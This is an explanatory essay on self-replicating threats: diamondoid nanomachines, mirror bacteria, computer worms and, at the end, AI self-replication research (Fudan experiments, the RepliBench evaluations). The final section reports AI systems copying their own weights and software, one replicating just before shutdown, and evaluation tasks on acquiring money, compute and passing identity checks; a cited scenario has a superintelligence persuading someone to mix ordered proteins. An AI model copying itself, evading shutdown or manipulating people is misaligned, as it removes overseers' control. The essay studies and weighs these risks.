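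How firmly an atom sticks in one place depends on the exact positions of the atoms around it. Smalley therefore argued that a robot arm inserting an atom would also have to control the neighbouring atoms, which would take an extra arm for each. All the arms would have to work in a space about one nanometre wide. They would not fit, because they would be made of atoms themselves and a diamond cube of that size contains only about 176 atoms. Smalley called this the fat fingers problem. He also described a sticky fingers problem, in which the atom bonds to the arm carrying it and the arm often cannot release it in the right place.

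Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. The atoms in a molecule are already bonded to one another, so an arm only has to position the molecule. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, do precise chemistry without fingers, and so do ribosomes. Smalley's reading was understandable, though, because *Engines of Creation* had said that assemblers would place atoms in almost any reasonable arrangement.

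Drexler and Smalley continued the argument in Chemical & Engineering News. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced their letters and included a drawing of how one of Drexler's tools might release a carbon atom. In the drawing, the tool holds the atom by a double bond and pushes it into a strained bond on the workpiece, where it attaches. The tool then twists by 90 degrees, which breaks half of the double bond, and pulls away to break the rest.

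Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he thought this left Drexler with a dilemma. Enzymes work in water, he wrote, and living things cannot make steel, copper or silicon crystals. A nanobot that relied on enzymes would need water, nutrients and a way to replace damaged enzymes, and would share many of the weaknesses of living things. One that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

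Drexler chose the dry option and described a factory in which conveyors and arms, instead of a liquid, bring molecules together. Because the molecules meet only where the machinery puts them, most unwanted reactions don't happen. He calculated that well-chosen reactions could run about a million times a second with very few mistakes.

In the last letter, Smalley wrote that when an arm pushes two molecules together, they will react, but usually not in the desired way. He compared expecting the desired reaction to pushing a boy and a girl together and expecting them to fall in love. He had seen no convincing argument that more than a very short list of reactions would work reliably. He also accused Drexler of frightening children, after reading essays in which many Houston schoolchildren worried about self-replicating nanobots.

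Smalley was wrong that controlled chemistry needs water. The Kurzweil Library's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* includes Drexler's later reply that many enzymes work without it, as chemists had known since 1984. Manufacturers also grow silicon and diamond from hot gases. In a 2004 letter, which appears in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that he had heard of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusions, but none who would endorse his claim about water.

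Smalley's point about the short list was better, because Drexler's answer rested on calculations. But a short list might be enough. In 2008 Freitas and Merkle published computer simulations of nine tools, made only of carbon, hydrogen and germanium, that together could in theory build diamond and more of themselves. Experiments are needed to determine whether the simulated reactions work in practice.

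### Heat, friction and dirt

Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, thought that Drexler's machines broke no physical law but would be extremely hard to make work. In Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004), he argued that designers cannot simply shrink ordinary machinery, because different forces matter at that scale. Water is so thick to a swimmer the size of a bacterium that, when it stops swimming, it coasts for less than the width of an atom. Surfaces stick together, and moving molecules constantly shake everything, an effect called Brownian motion.

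Cells make use of these conditions. Proteins fold partly because the jostling lets them try many positions, and molecules drift to where a cell needs them without pipes or conveyors. Jones therefore expected advanced nanotechnology to use soft materials and copy biological designs. He also thought people should stop worrying about grey goo, since engineers would struggle to improve on organisms that evolution had adapted so well to these conditions.

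Stiffness reduces the shaking. The typical distance by which heat displaces the tip of an arm is

σ = √(kT / s)

where T is the temperature in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant and s is the arm's stiffness. At room temperature kT is about 4.1 × 10^-21 joules. An arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre would wander by about 0.02 nanometres, while an arm a hundred times softer would wander by 0.2. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are 0.15 nanometres apart, so only the stiff arm could reliably tell one from the next. Cooling the arm with liquid nitrogen would halve the wandering.

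Jones accepted Drexler's calculation that an arm could be steady enough to aim at a single atom. But in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, a 2005 post on his blog Soft Machines, he objected that a whole machine has many moving parts, and that their supports would shake too. He also noted that some tiny diamonds develop a graphite-like coating, which suggests that small diamond gears might not keep their shape. Simulations had also found more friction between sliding diamond surfaces than Drexler had estimated in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992). More friction would mean more waste heat, which is the main limit on how fast Freitas's machines could eat.

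Supporters have answered some of these points. A commenter on *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, a forum post about Jones's critique, pointed out that adamantane, a ten-atom piece of the diamond lattice with hydrogen on its surface, can melt at 270 °C and crystallise again without turning into graphite. Freitas and Merkle note that cells contain recognisable motors, bearings and cables, so such parts can work at this scale. In a letter included in Foresight Institute's *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, supporters call Jones's problems "research challenges, not showstoppers" and say that sealed housings would protect the gears from dirt.

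But a sealed machine must still take in materials, and this is the hardest of the problems Jones raises for a replicator that operates outdoors. Stray water or oxygen could get in with them, react with the machinery and ruin it. Biological pumps are a poor model because they can let in some wrong molecules without causing harm.

The intakes of Freitas's aerovore might have to be very selective. The machine would contain more than five billion carbon atoms, gathered from carbon dioxide, and air contains about 500 molecules of oxygen for every molecule of carbon dioxide. At least 2.5 trillion oxygen molecules would therefore strike the intakes while it collected its carbon. If one oxygen molecule could disable the machine, the intakes could let through no more than about one in 2.5 trillion. Three filters in a row could achieve this if each let through only one in 15,000, and a machine that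 could repair itself might need less selective filters. A factory with tanks of purified feedstock would need much less filtering.

Jones proposed simulations and experiments to test each problem. In the comments he wrote that he would reject a $50 million proposal to develop the technology, but would spend $2 million on these preliminary studies. There was little progress for years. Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use* notes the lack of any substantial effort after 2008 to settle the questions he had raised.

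The US National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) also left the question open. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency that such manufacturing systems might eventually reach. The calculations used accepted science, but showing that a structure would be stable does not show how to build it. The report compared the field to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets, published 54 years before a rocket reached orbit, and to studies of space elevators, which nobody has yet built.

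### Placing atoms in the laboratory

Scientists move single atoms with scanning probe microscopes, which bring a very sharp tip to within about a nanometre of a surface. Building a machine requires strong bonds, but most of the early experiments that the National Research Council's committee described moved metal atoms on smooth metal, where the bonds are weak and the patterns last only at very low temperatures.

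Researchers at Osaka University came closer in 2003, when they used mechanical contact to pull a single silicon atom out of a crystal's surface and then put one back. In 2016 physicists at Delft University of Technology stored about a kilobyte of data by shifting gaps in a layer of chlorine atoms on copper. They arranged thousands of gaps, largely by computer, but the result was a flat pattern at −196 °C.

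Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had criticised Freitas's proposals in detail, won British public funding in 2008 to test ideas about building with diamond. His team learned to flip pairs of silicon atoms between two positions using only mechanical force, but did not build any diamond.

The most relevant recent work comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around a common problem with these microscopes, that nobody knows exactly how the last few atoms of the tip are arranged. Molecules designed to serve as tools are placed on a flat surface, and the probe carries the workpiece. The paper's sixty authors include Freitas and Merkle, along with Damian Allis, who had worked with Drexler twenty years earlier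 on a computer design for a tool to deliver pairs of carbon atoms.

The company's experiments now do something similar. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026), molecules deliver pairs of carbon atoms to chosen places on a hydrogen-covered silicon surface. The experimenters first make each place reactive. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) describes adding carbon to bare silicon and removing silicon atoms from it, which produced several previously unreported structures.

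These results weaken Smalley's argument about fingers, because the tools release their carbon where the experimenters want it and need no extra arms to control the neighbouring atoms. The results do less to answer his doubts about the range of workable reactions, because they cover only a few reactions on one kind of surface.

Speed and reliability would also have to improve enormously. The smallest replicator that Freitas considered has 70 million atoms. An experimenter who placed one atom a minute, day and night, would need 133 years to build it. If one placement in a thousand went wrong, the finished machine would have 70,000 misplaced atoms. For an even chance of placing every atom correctly, the error rate would have to be below

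0.69 / (7 × 10^7) ≈ 10^-8,

or about one mistake in a hundred million. A machine could tolerate some mistakes, as cells do. Ribosomes choose a wrong amino acid roughly once in several thousand steps, and cells break down many of the faulty proteins.

The experiments are also very far from closure. The microscope is vastly larger than the structures it builds, and people supply its power, clean surfaces and tool molecules. Each tool gives up its carbon when used, so every operation needs a fresh or recharged tool. The work demonstrates single steps in a possible manufacturing process, but nobody has yet used such steps to make a working tool, let alone a machine that makes tools. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that promotes diamondoid manufacturing, has kept a list of unsolved technical problems since 2001 and calls the list "almost certainly incomplete".

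### The argument over diamondoid bacteria

Critics of Yudkowsky's scenario point to this slow progress. The 2023 essay *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* traced the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" mainly to Yudkowsky and found that research on building with diamond had largely stalled. It argued that such machines would probably take decades, even with AI to speed up the work. The Ottawa experiments have since shown that research is continuing, but they have not produced anything like a bacterium.

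Yudkowsky replies that a superintelligence would not have to follow the path people have taken. In his 2022 scenario, the AI sends DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then persuades someone to mix them in a beaker. The proteins assemble themselves into a simple factory, which builds the diamondoid machines.

Drexler had suggested a similar route in his letters to Smalley. Engineers would start with molecular machines that work in a liquid and provide a little control over where reactions happen, then use that control to build better machines. Jones called this a transition between "two completely incompatible environments", because protein machines need to be flexible and wet, while diamond ones need to be stiff, dry and clean. He did not see how it could happen, though he accepted that it was hard to judge without a concrete proposal.

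A superintelligence might find a way to build such machines, but it would probably need experiments. Chemists can calculate how a few dozen atoms behave much more accurately than how a whole machine behaves, and the National Research Council's committee had warned about this gap between modelling a structure and building it. A very capable AI could choose better experiments and need fewer of them. The main disagreement is over how many it would need, and neither the critics' estimate of decades nor Yudkowsky's beaker scenario is based on measurements.

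Yudkowsky's wider argument does not depend on diamond, because a superintelligence could redesign algae instead.

### Factories that need a supplier

Even if assemblers are possible, there may be no good reason to make them able to operate in the natural environment. Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, and Drexler argued this in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a 2004 paper in the journal Nanotechnology. They proposed desktop factories in which fixed arms pass parts along a line and assemble them into larger products. A factory could build another factory, so production could still keep doubling, but the factories could not move about, use natural resources or mutate.

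Such a factory could make all its own parts but could not obtain its own materials or energy, so its owner could stop it by turning off its power or chemical supply. It would also be simpler than grey goo, which would have to fit all its abilities into something the size of a bacterium. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that fear of runaway replicators had distracted people from more serious questions, such as competition between countries. He also told the journal Nature that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

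This was a change from his warning in *Engines of Creation* that the world could not afford "certain kinds of accidents". In an interview with the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2015), he distinguished the kind of manufacturing in that book from the kind in *Nanosystems*, which already described factories.

The argument is convincing about accidents. A part that fell out of a factory would do nothing, just as a robot arm unbolted from a car plant does nothing. To turn into grey goo, a factory would have to acquire several complicated abilities that its designers had left out. An accident would therefore be likely only if someone had already built a free-living replicator, perhaps for research.

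Phoenix and Drexler thought that deliberately building a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine would be very difficult, and that few people would want to do it because other weapons would be easier to build and more useful. They still wanted governments to prohibit anything resembling one. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology suggested that someone might use grey goo for blackmail, or that hobbyists might release it for the challenge.

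In *Molecular Manufacturing*, Freitas (2006) argued that having a safe version of a technology does not prevent anyone from building a dangerous one. Societies allow fireworks and restrict military explosives, and he expected them to treat nanotechnology the same way. He opposed a ban on all research because he thought it would fail and would mostly hold back the responsible groups that might develop defences.

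Safe factories could also make dangerous replicators easier to build. Someone with a factory that could make almost any small machine might need only a design for a replicator, and designs are easy to copy. Manufacturers could program the factories to refuse such designs, but the protection would last only as long as nobody removed the restriction or built a factory without it.

### How likely experts thought it was

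In a July 2004 report commissioned by the British government, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering concluded that self-replicating nanomachines were too remote a prospect to concern regulators. Regulators had more immediate problems, such as whether tiny particles in ordinary products were toxic. Jones wrote the same summer that engineering synthetic life better adapted to the Earth than natural life was unrealistic for at least twenty years. Those twenty years have passed, and nobody has come close to doing it.

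Some people who study catastrophes were more worried. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute informally surveyed participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks, asking how likely various disasters were before 2100.

| Median estimate, 2008 | At least a billion deaths | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 10% | 5% |
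| Nanotechnology accident | 1% | 0.5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 5% | 5% |

Participants considered nanotechnology weapons as likely as superintelligent AI to cause extinction, and ten times as likely as a nanotechnology accident. The gap between weapons and accidents fits Phoenix and Drexler's view that people should worry more about military use than about accidents. But nanotechnology weapons would not have to copy themselves, so the 5 per cent is not an estimate of the risk from grey goo. The respondents had also chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes, and Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers not to take the numbers too seriously.

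Later estimates are scarce and mostly lower. In a 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong put the chance that nanotechnology would end civilisation for good within a century at about 0.01 per cent, one five-hundredth of the survey's figure for extinction by weapons. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord did not estimate the risk from nanotechnology separately. He grouped it with other human-made dangers and put their combined chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in fifty.

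All of these figures predate the Ottawa experiments, and none is based on past cases or a model of how the technology might develop. The gap between 5 per cent and 0.01 per cent mainly reflects different guesses about whether advanced nanotechnology will arrive this century and what people would do with it.

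## Mirror bacteria

Bacteria already replicate, whereas nobody knows whether a diamondoid replicator could work. A mirror bacterium would have the same design as an ordinary one, except that its molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. It would be no more intelligent than any other microbe. Nobody has made one. In December 2024, a group of scientists, including some who had hoped to make one, warned against doing so because it might spread through the world's ecosystems and kill many of the plants, animals and people it infected.

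### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms that, like left and right hands, have the same parts but can't be turned to match each other. Chemists call this property chirality, or handedness. Living things mostly use only one form of each molecule. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) states that the amino acids that make up proteins are almost exclusively left-handed, while sugars, including those in DNA, are right-handed.

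Handedness matters because the molecules in a cell work by fitting together, as a hand fits a glove. People can taste left-handed glucose but get no energy from it, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, because their enzymes fit only the right-handed kind. Some simple molecules, such as water and carbon dioxide, are identical to their mirror images, so both normal and mirror cells could use them.

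Two mirror molecules fit each other as well as two ordinary ones do. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) points out that, with suitable food, a mirror bacterium would therefore grow just like the bacterium it was modelled on and be just as hardy or feeble. It would differ in how it interacted with ordinary life. Evolution cannot reverse all of a cell's molecules at once, so living things have probably never had to defend themselves against a mirror cell.

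### Why natural defences might fail

Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules. In people and other vertebrates, immune cells also cut up foreign proteins and display the pieces, which helps start antibody production. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Plants and invertebrates seem to have similar weaknesses, although scientists know less about their immune systems.

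Bacteria often get through the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy body destroys them. A mirror bacterium might survive and multiply instead. It would not need toxins to do harm. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) describes how unchecked growth might cause a condition like sepsis or overwhelm vital organs. Growth need not be fast. A single bacterium that doubled once a day would become about a trillion in forty days, if its food lasted.

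Jack Szostak, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist who helped lead the group behind the warning, predicts in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that mirror bacteria would completely or almost completely escape immune systems. Others are less sure. AAI notes that some defences depend less on handedness, including certain antimicrobial peptides (small proteins that kill microbes) and one branch of the complement system, a set of blood proteins that attacks bacteria.

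The mismatch would also hinder the bacterium. Many bacteria cause disease by attaching to or entering their host's cells, and a mirror bacterium might be unable to do either. The Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), which summarises a meeting of British experts, concludes that nobody knows how far this would offset the advantage of evading the immune system. A mirror bacterium that stayed outside the cells could still do harm as a cancer does, by taking up oxygen, nutrients and space. A mirror virus would be much less of a worry, because viruses need a cell's machinery to copy themselves and ordinary cells could not copy a mirror virus.

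For the same reason, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not multiply inside mirror bacteria. Szostak says he is completely certain of this. It is less clear whether single-celled predators and small worms could survive by eating them. Some people argue that predators would soon adapt, because a few microbes can already digest left-handed glucose and many organisms have enzymes that convert amino acids between their left- and right-handed forms.

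According to the technical report that accompanied the warning, animals might be slow to evolve the ability to eat mirror bacteria. An animal has to break down its prey's proteins, sugars and fats before it can use them, and one well-studied worm needs dozens of enzymes to digest bacteria. To digest mirror bacteria, the worm would have to evolve new versions of many of these enzymes, which might not happen even in millions of years. Bacteria that scavenge dead mirror cells could probably adapt faster, since they can live on a single kind of molecule.

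### The warning and its authors

A few years earlier, mirror bacteria had seemed merely exciting. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (2026), the science journalist Stephen Ornes describes a workshop held around 2019 to find ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who attended, recalled that everybody thought mirror bacteria were "cool". Ornes also reports that Open Philanthropy began funding Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that same year to study biological risks, including mirror bacteria.

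Glass and Esvelt were among the 38 scientists who signed the warning in the journal *Science*. Two of the signatories wrote in Think Global Health that the group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. The biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay had hoped to help create mirror life. Most of the group had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk.

They could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would invade many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Even one that infected fewer species could do irreversible harm. The technical report, which Hanks quotes in The Debrief, warns that the bacteria might drive vulnerable species to extinction, and that losing a species that many others depend on could disrupt whole ecosystems.

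The group did not say how likely any of this was. According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the roughly 300-page report. Kay said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that there was not enough information to estimate the risk definitively. The scientists who gave up their own plans had little to gain from exaggerating the danger, which makes their concern more credible. But with no mirror bacterium to test, they had to reason from experiments on mirror molecules and knowledge of ordinary bacteria.

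Estimates of how soon anyone could make mirror bacteria vary widely. The *Science* article said at least a decade, with large investments and major technical advances. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* gives ten to thirty years and a cost of about half a billion dollars. The experts at the British meeting broadly agreed on "at least decades" and questioned whether it was possible at all, though they did not rule out a sudden breakthrough. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the technical report warns that ordinary, well-intentioned research would probably lead to mirror bacteria eventually if nobody raised serious concerns.

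### Whether they could find enough food

Most of the sugars and amino acids in nature would have the wrong handedness for a mirror bacterium. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas at Austin, argues in the *Scientific American* article "Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn" that this would put it at a severe disadvantage against natural competitors.

Adamala and colleagues accept that food would be harder for mirror bacteria to find but argue that there would be enough. Some nutrients have no handedness, and The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* gives glycerol as an example. Many common bacteria can grow well in the laboratory on these nutrients alone, so their mirror versions could too. Adamala and colleagues say that such nutrients are plentiful enough in many natural environments, including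 inside animals and plants.

They also argue that mirror bacteria could make up for slow growth by dying less often. Suppose ordinary bacteria in a patch of sea would double every day if nothing killed them, but viruses and predators kill them just as fast, so their numbers stay the same. Mirror bacteria find so little food that they would double only every five days, but they die at a tenth of the ordinary rate. Each day they gain a fifth of a doubling and lose a tenth of a doubling, so their numbers double every ten days. If they started with one cell for every million ordinary ones, they would catch up in about 200 days, provided their food lasted.

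If mirror bacteria died at half the ordinary rate instead, more would die each day than were produced, and they would die out. These figures are invented, and nobody can provide real ones yet. Mirror bacteria would still die from starvation, drying out and sunlight, so escaping viruses and predators might not be enough for them to survive.

The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises a September 2025 workshop at which speakers disagreed about the threat. They listed basic open questions, such as whether mirror cells could survive in nature and how they would compete for nutrients. One difficulty they raised was that ecologists have data only on existing organisms, which are the ones that survived. Even if most newcomers to an ecosystem fail, their record may be a poor guide to how a newcomer without natural enemies would fare.

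### Why a photosynthetic form matters

The objection about food would not apply to a mirror bacterium that lived by photosynthesis. Deepa Agashe, an evolutionary biologist who signed the warning, told The Scientist that such a bacterium would need only light and carbon dioxide, both of which a mirror cell could use. It would also need minerals such as nitrate and phosphate, but these, like carbon dioxide, have no handedness. The British experts thought this form arguably posed the greatest threat because it could make its own food.

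It would still face the shortages of nitrogen and phosphorus that held back cyanobacteria. The sea contains about 9 × 10^13 kg of dissolved phosphorus, and plankton typically contain about 41 times as much carbon as phosphorus by weight. If mirror plankton took up all of the phosphorus, they would contain

9 × 10^13 × 41 ≈ 3.7 × 10^15 kg

of carbon, roughly four times as much as the air now holds as carbon dioxide. This would take centuries at least, because most of the phosphorus is in deep water, but mirror plankton could take over the sunlit surface much sooner.

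A limit on the number of mirror bacteria would not necessarily protect other life. Animals and microbes eat most ordinary plankton within weeks, returning its nutrients to the water. If few organisms could digest mirror plankton, the nutrients would stay in its living and dead cells. Ordinary plankton would then grow less, and the fish that depend on it would go hungry even if mirror bacteria never infected them.

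### Treatment and containment

Doctors might be able to treat some infections. Most antibiotics are handed and would not work, but WHO expects a few existing ones to work, and chemists could develop others. Vaccines should also be possible. The British experts were fairly optimistic about treating infections but noted that nobody could give antibiotics to a whole ecosystem. Current outbreak detection systems would also miss mirror bacteria, because they detect only molecules of the usual handedness.

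As with Freitas's aerovores, defenders would have to reach every part of the environment before the mirror bacteria recovered. They might release mirror versions of the viruses that kill bacteria. Unlike Freitas's nets, these viruses would multiply by themselves. According to the technical report, they would probably reduce the bacteria's maximum population but not prevent great and irreversible harm. In nature, viruses usually limit bacterial populations without wiping them out, and a few surviving mirror bacteria would be enough to infect new victims.

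Scientists could make a mirror bacterium dependent on a substance that exists only in the laboratory, much as a lunar factory might depend on microchips from Earth. Adamala and colleagues think this would be inadequate because the bacteria might evolve to do without the substance, or somebody might deliberately remove the safeguard. Freitas had made much the same objection to relying on safe nanofactories.

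### How far it resembles grey goo

A mirror bacterium would multiply without planning, and it might escape the controls that normally limit bacterial growth. It complicates the argument that grey goo is unlikely because bacteria already replicate themselves and have not consumed the biosphere. A mirror bacterium would use the same kinds of material and energy as ordinary bacteria but have far fewer natural enemies.

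Unlike Drexler's and Freitas's machines, a mirror bacterium would be a living thing made of water, proteins and fats. Bacteria already have complete closure, so we know that a machine with this design could gather its own materials and copy itself outdoors. That makes a mirror bacterium a more credible threat than a diamondoid replicator, though both are hypothetical.

A mirror bacterium would also be a much weaker replicator than the nanobot. It would grow no faster than ordinary bacteria, so it could not copy itself in 100 seconds or turn forests into copies of itself within hours. Most living matter would be poor food for it. It would kill by infecting other organisms or taking nutrients they needed, and many species might survive. Unlike a carefully designed nanomachine, which might never mutate, a mirror bacterium would certainly mutate, and its descendants could adapt to new habitats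 and hosts. If they displaced much of today's life, they would replace it with another kind of life that could go on evolving.

A mirror bacterium would need no intelligence, but it could not arise naturally, so highly intelligent makers would have to create it. Governments therefore have a chance to prevent its creation.

### Attempts to prevent it

Adamala and colleagues recommended banning research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and asked funders to declare that they will not support it. They did not want new limits on most research into mirror molecules, which can be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The British experts drew the same distinction. They warned that a ban on everything called "mirror life" would stop valuable medical work and leave the country less able to manage the risks.

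In February 2025 scientists marked the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference, at which biologists had agreed on safety rules for moving genes between organisms. Those rules shaped American regulation and the safety levels that laboratories use worldwide, according to ORF Middle East. The anniversary brought calls for similar guardrails on mirror biology. But the Asilomar rules let most research continue in suitable laboratories, whereas the signatories of the 2024 warning do not think any laboratory would be safe enough for mirror bacteria. More meetings followed in September 2025, including one in Manchester, which Nautilus reported, and the National Academies workshop in Washington.

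In February 2026, WHO said that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm and that it had few foreseeable benefits. In March 2026, *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called the risks of mirror molecules low but those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high". It proposed a global forum to agree on "red lines" that researchers should not cross.

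Those lines are hard to choose, because drawing them too early would block useful research and drawing them too late might not prevent anything. WHO reports that some scientists would forbid making a mirror ribosome. Ellington, despite his doubts about how well mirror bacteria would compete, told the Washington workshop that making one might be a red line. Another speaker thought it was too early to choose specific safety measures. More experiments could settle some of the dispute. The signatories support studying how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, which does not require making a mirror cell.

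In July 2026 the research organisation RAND published *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, which aims to stop anyone, anywhere, from making mirror life. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, has a working group on mirror-life policy. The National University of Singapore hosted an international conference on 28 September, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life"). The article also reports that The Economist has urged countries to agree not to fund the creation of mirror organisms, to check orders for unusual biochemical components, and to restrict AI systems that could help with such research.

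Recommendations from WHO, the UN board and RAND do not bind any laboratory. But while the work costs hundreds of millions of dollars, few others could pay for it if the main public funders refused. The UN board expects further progress to make mirror life cheaper and easier to create, which would let more people attempt it without those funders.

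## Software that copies itself

Programmers have been writing software that copies itself for decades, while nobody has made a mirror bacterium or a diamondoid replicator. Some of this software has spread around the world within minutes, but all of it has run on computers that people built and supplied with electricity.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the early internet. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone having to open it. Morris's worm entered computers through flaws in common software, then looked for more to infect. In *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, the computer scientist Eugene Spafford calls it the first major network-wide attack on computer systems.

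Morris apparently wanted to show how poor network security was, not to damage anything, and the worm contained no instructions to delete files. He designed it to use little computing time so that it could spread widely without attracting attention.

The Morris worm overloaded computers because Robert Morris misjudged how often it would reinfect them. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy. Administrators could have defeated this check by making their computers always answer yes, so Morris had the worm copy itself anyway about one time in seven. He expected routine restarts, every week or two, to clear the extra copies. But the worm tried to enter each computer far more often than he expected. A computer that received 70 attempts a day would gain about ten extra copies a day, and every copy used processing time and attacked other computers. Copies appeared much faster than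 restarts removed them.

Spafford reports in *The Internet Worm Incident* that the worm spread to thousands of machines and disrupted internet connections for many days. The usual figure of 6,000 machines is a guess that assumes the internet had 60,000 computers and the worm reached a tenth of them.

Morris and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the clogged network delayed the message. Programmers at several universities took the worm apart, worked out which flaws it used and sent out repairs within about a day. Restarting a computer removed the worm, but it came back unless someone had repaired the flaws or disconnected the machine. The worm could not respond to the repairs because it could use only the methods Morris had given it. Spafford describes its parts in detail in *The Internet Worm Program*.

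Later worms were simpler and faster. The Slammer worm of 2003 was only 376 bytes long, or about 3,000 bits, far below the million bits that Freitas and Merkle thought enough for many replicators. It exploited a flaw for which a patch had been available for six months. At first it doubled every 8.5 seconds, nearly twelve times as fast as Freitas's nanomachine. It infected about 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes. At its initial rate it would have infected them all in little more than two minutes, but its traffic clogged the networks and it began to run out of vulnerable computers.

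The number of vulnerable computers limits how many a worm can infect. Code Red, which attacked a widely used Microsoft web server, infected 359,000 computers in July 2001. Witty, which attacked one company's security products in 2004, infected only about 12,000.

### The Fudan experiments

An AI system has much more to copy. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, depends on billions of numbers called weights, which can fill 100 gigabytes or more. To act on a computer, it also needs software that passes its commands to the machine and returns the results. A complete copy needs both the weights and this software, on a computer powerful enough to run them.

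In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (December 2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed that two AI systems could already copy themselves. The systems used models from Meta and Alibaba whose weights anyone could download. The researchers told each system to replicate itself and left it to work out how. The system using Meta's model succeeded in five of ten trials, and the one using Alibaba's succeeded in nine. OpenAI and Google had reported that their own, more capable models could not do this.

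The systems sometimes ran into problems. When one lacked the usual tools for checking a network connection, it wrote a replacement. Another identified a possible conflict between two programs and shut down the one running its own model, which ended the trial.

Critics replied that the task was fairly trivial. The researchers supplied the files and the computer, and the systems mainly had to copy files, check settings and start programs. The team had first tried copying between two linked computers, but in the ten trials it reported, each system only had to start a second copy on the same machine, which had eight powerful processors. A person could write a short script to do the same thing without AI. Ten trials also leave a wide margin of error, since a system that succeeds in five could have a true success rate anywhere from about 24 to 76 per cent.

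In another experiment, a system copied itself just before the researchers shut it down. They had added code that detected the shutdown signal and instructed the system to replicate, so the result doesn't show that the system was trying to preserve itself.

A follow-up from Fudan, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), defends the work as the first test of the whole task, since earlier evaluations had tested only parts of it. Testing the whole task is an advantage, but the task was easy because it left out the hardest parts, earning money and obtaining processors, which Pan and colleagues had left for future work.

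### Testing the steps separately

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations that includes some of those harder parts. The evaluations cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, starting a copy on it, and keeping the copy running. In some tasks, the model has to pass a financial service's identity checks or buy computing power from a cloud company.

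AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this rise in December 2025, along with AISI's judgement that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The best models were good at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install copies and keep control of the computers.

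A model can score well on each step of a task and still be unlikely to complete them all. If an attempt needed four steps, each with a 60 per cent chance of success, all four would succeed only about 13 per cent of the time. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites another RepliBench result, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored over 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. But this score counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts worked, so a model that succeeded in only 7 per cent of attempts could score over 50 per cent.

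A replicator can spread even with a low success rate, as long as each copy makes, on average, more than one other before someone shuts it down. With a 13 per cent success rate, a copy that could make 20 attempts would produce an average of 2.6 new ones. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether failed attempts alert defenders, which simplified tests do not measure.

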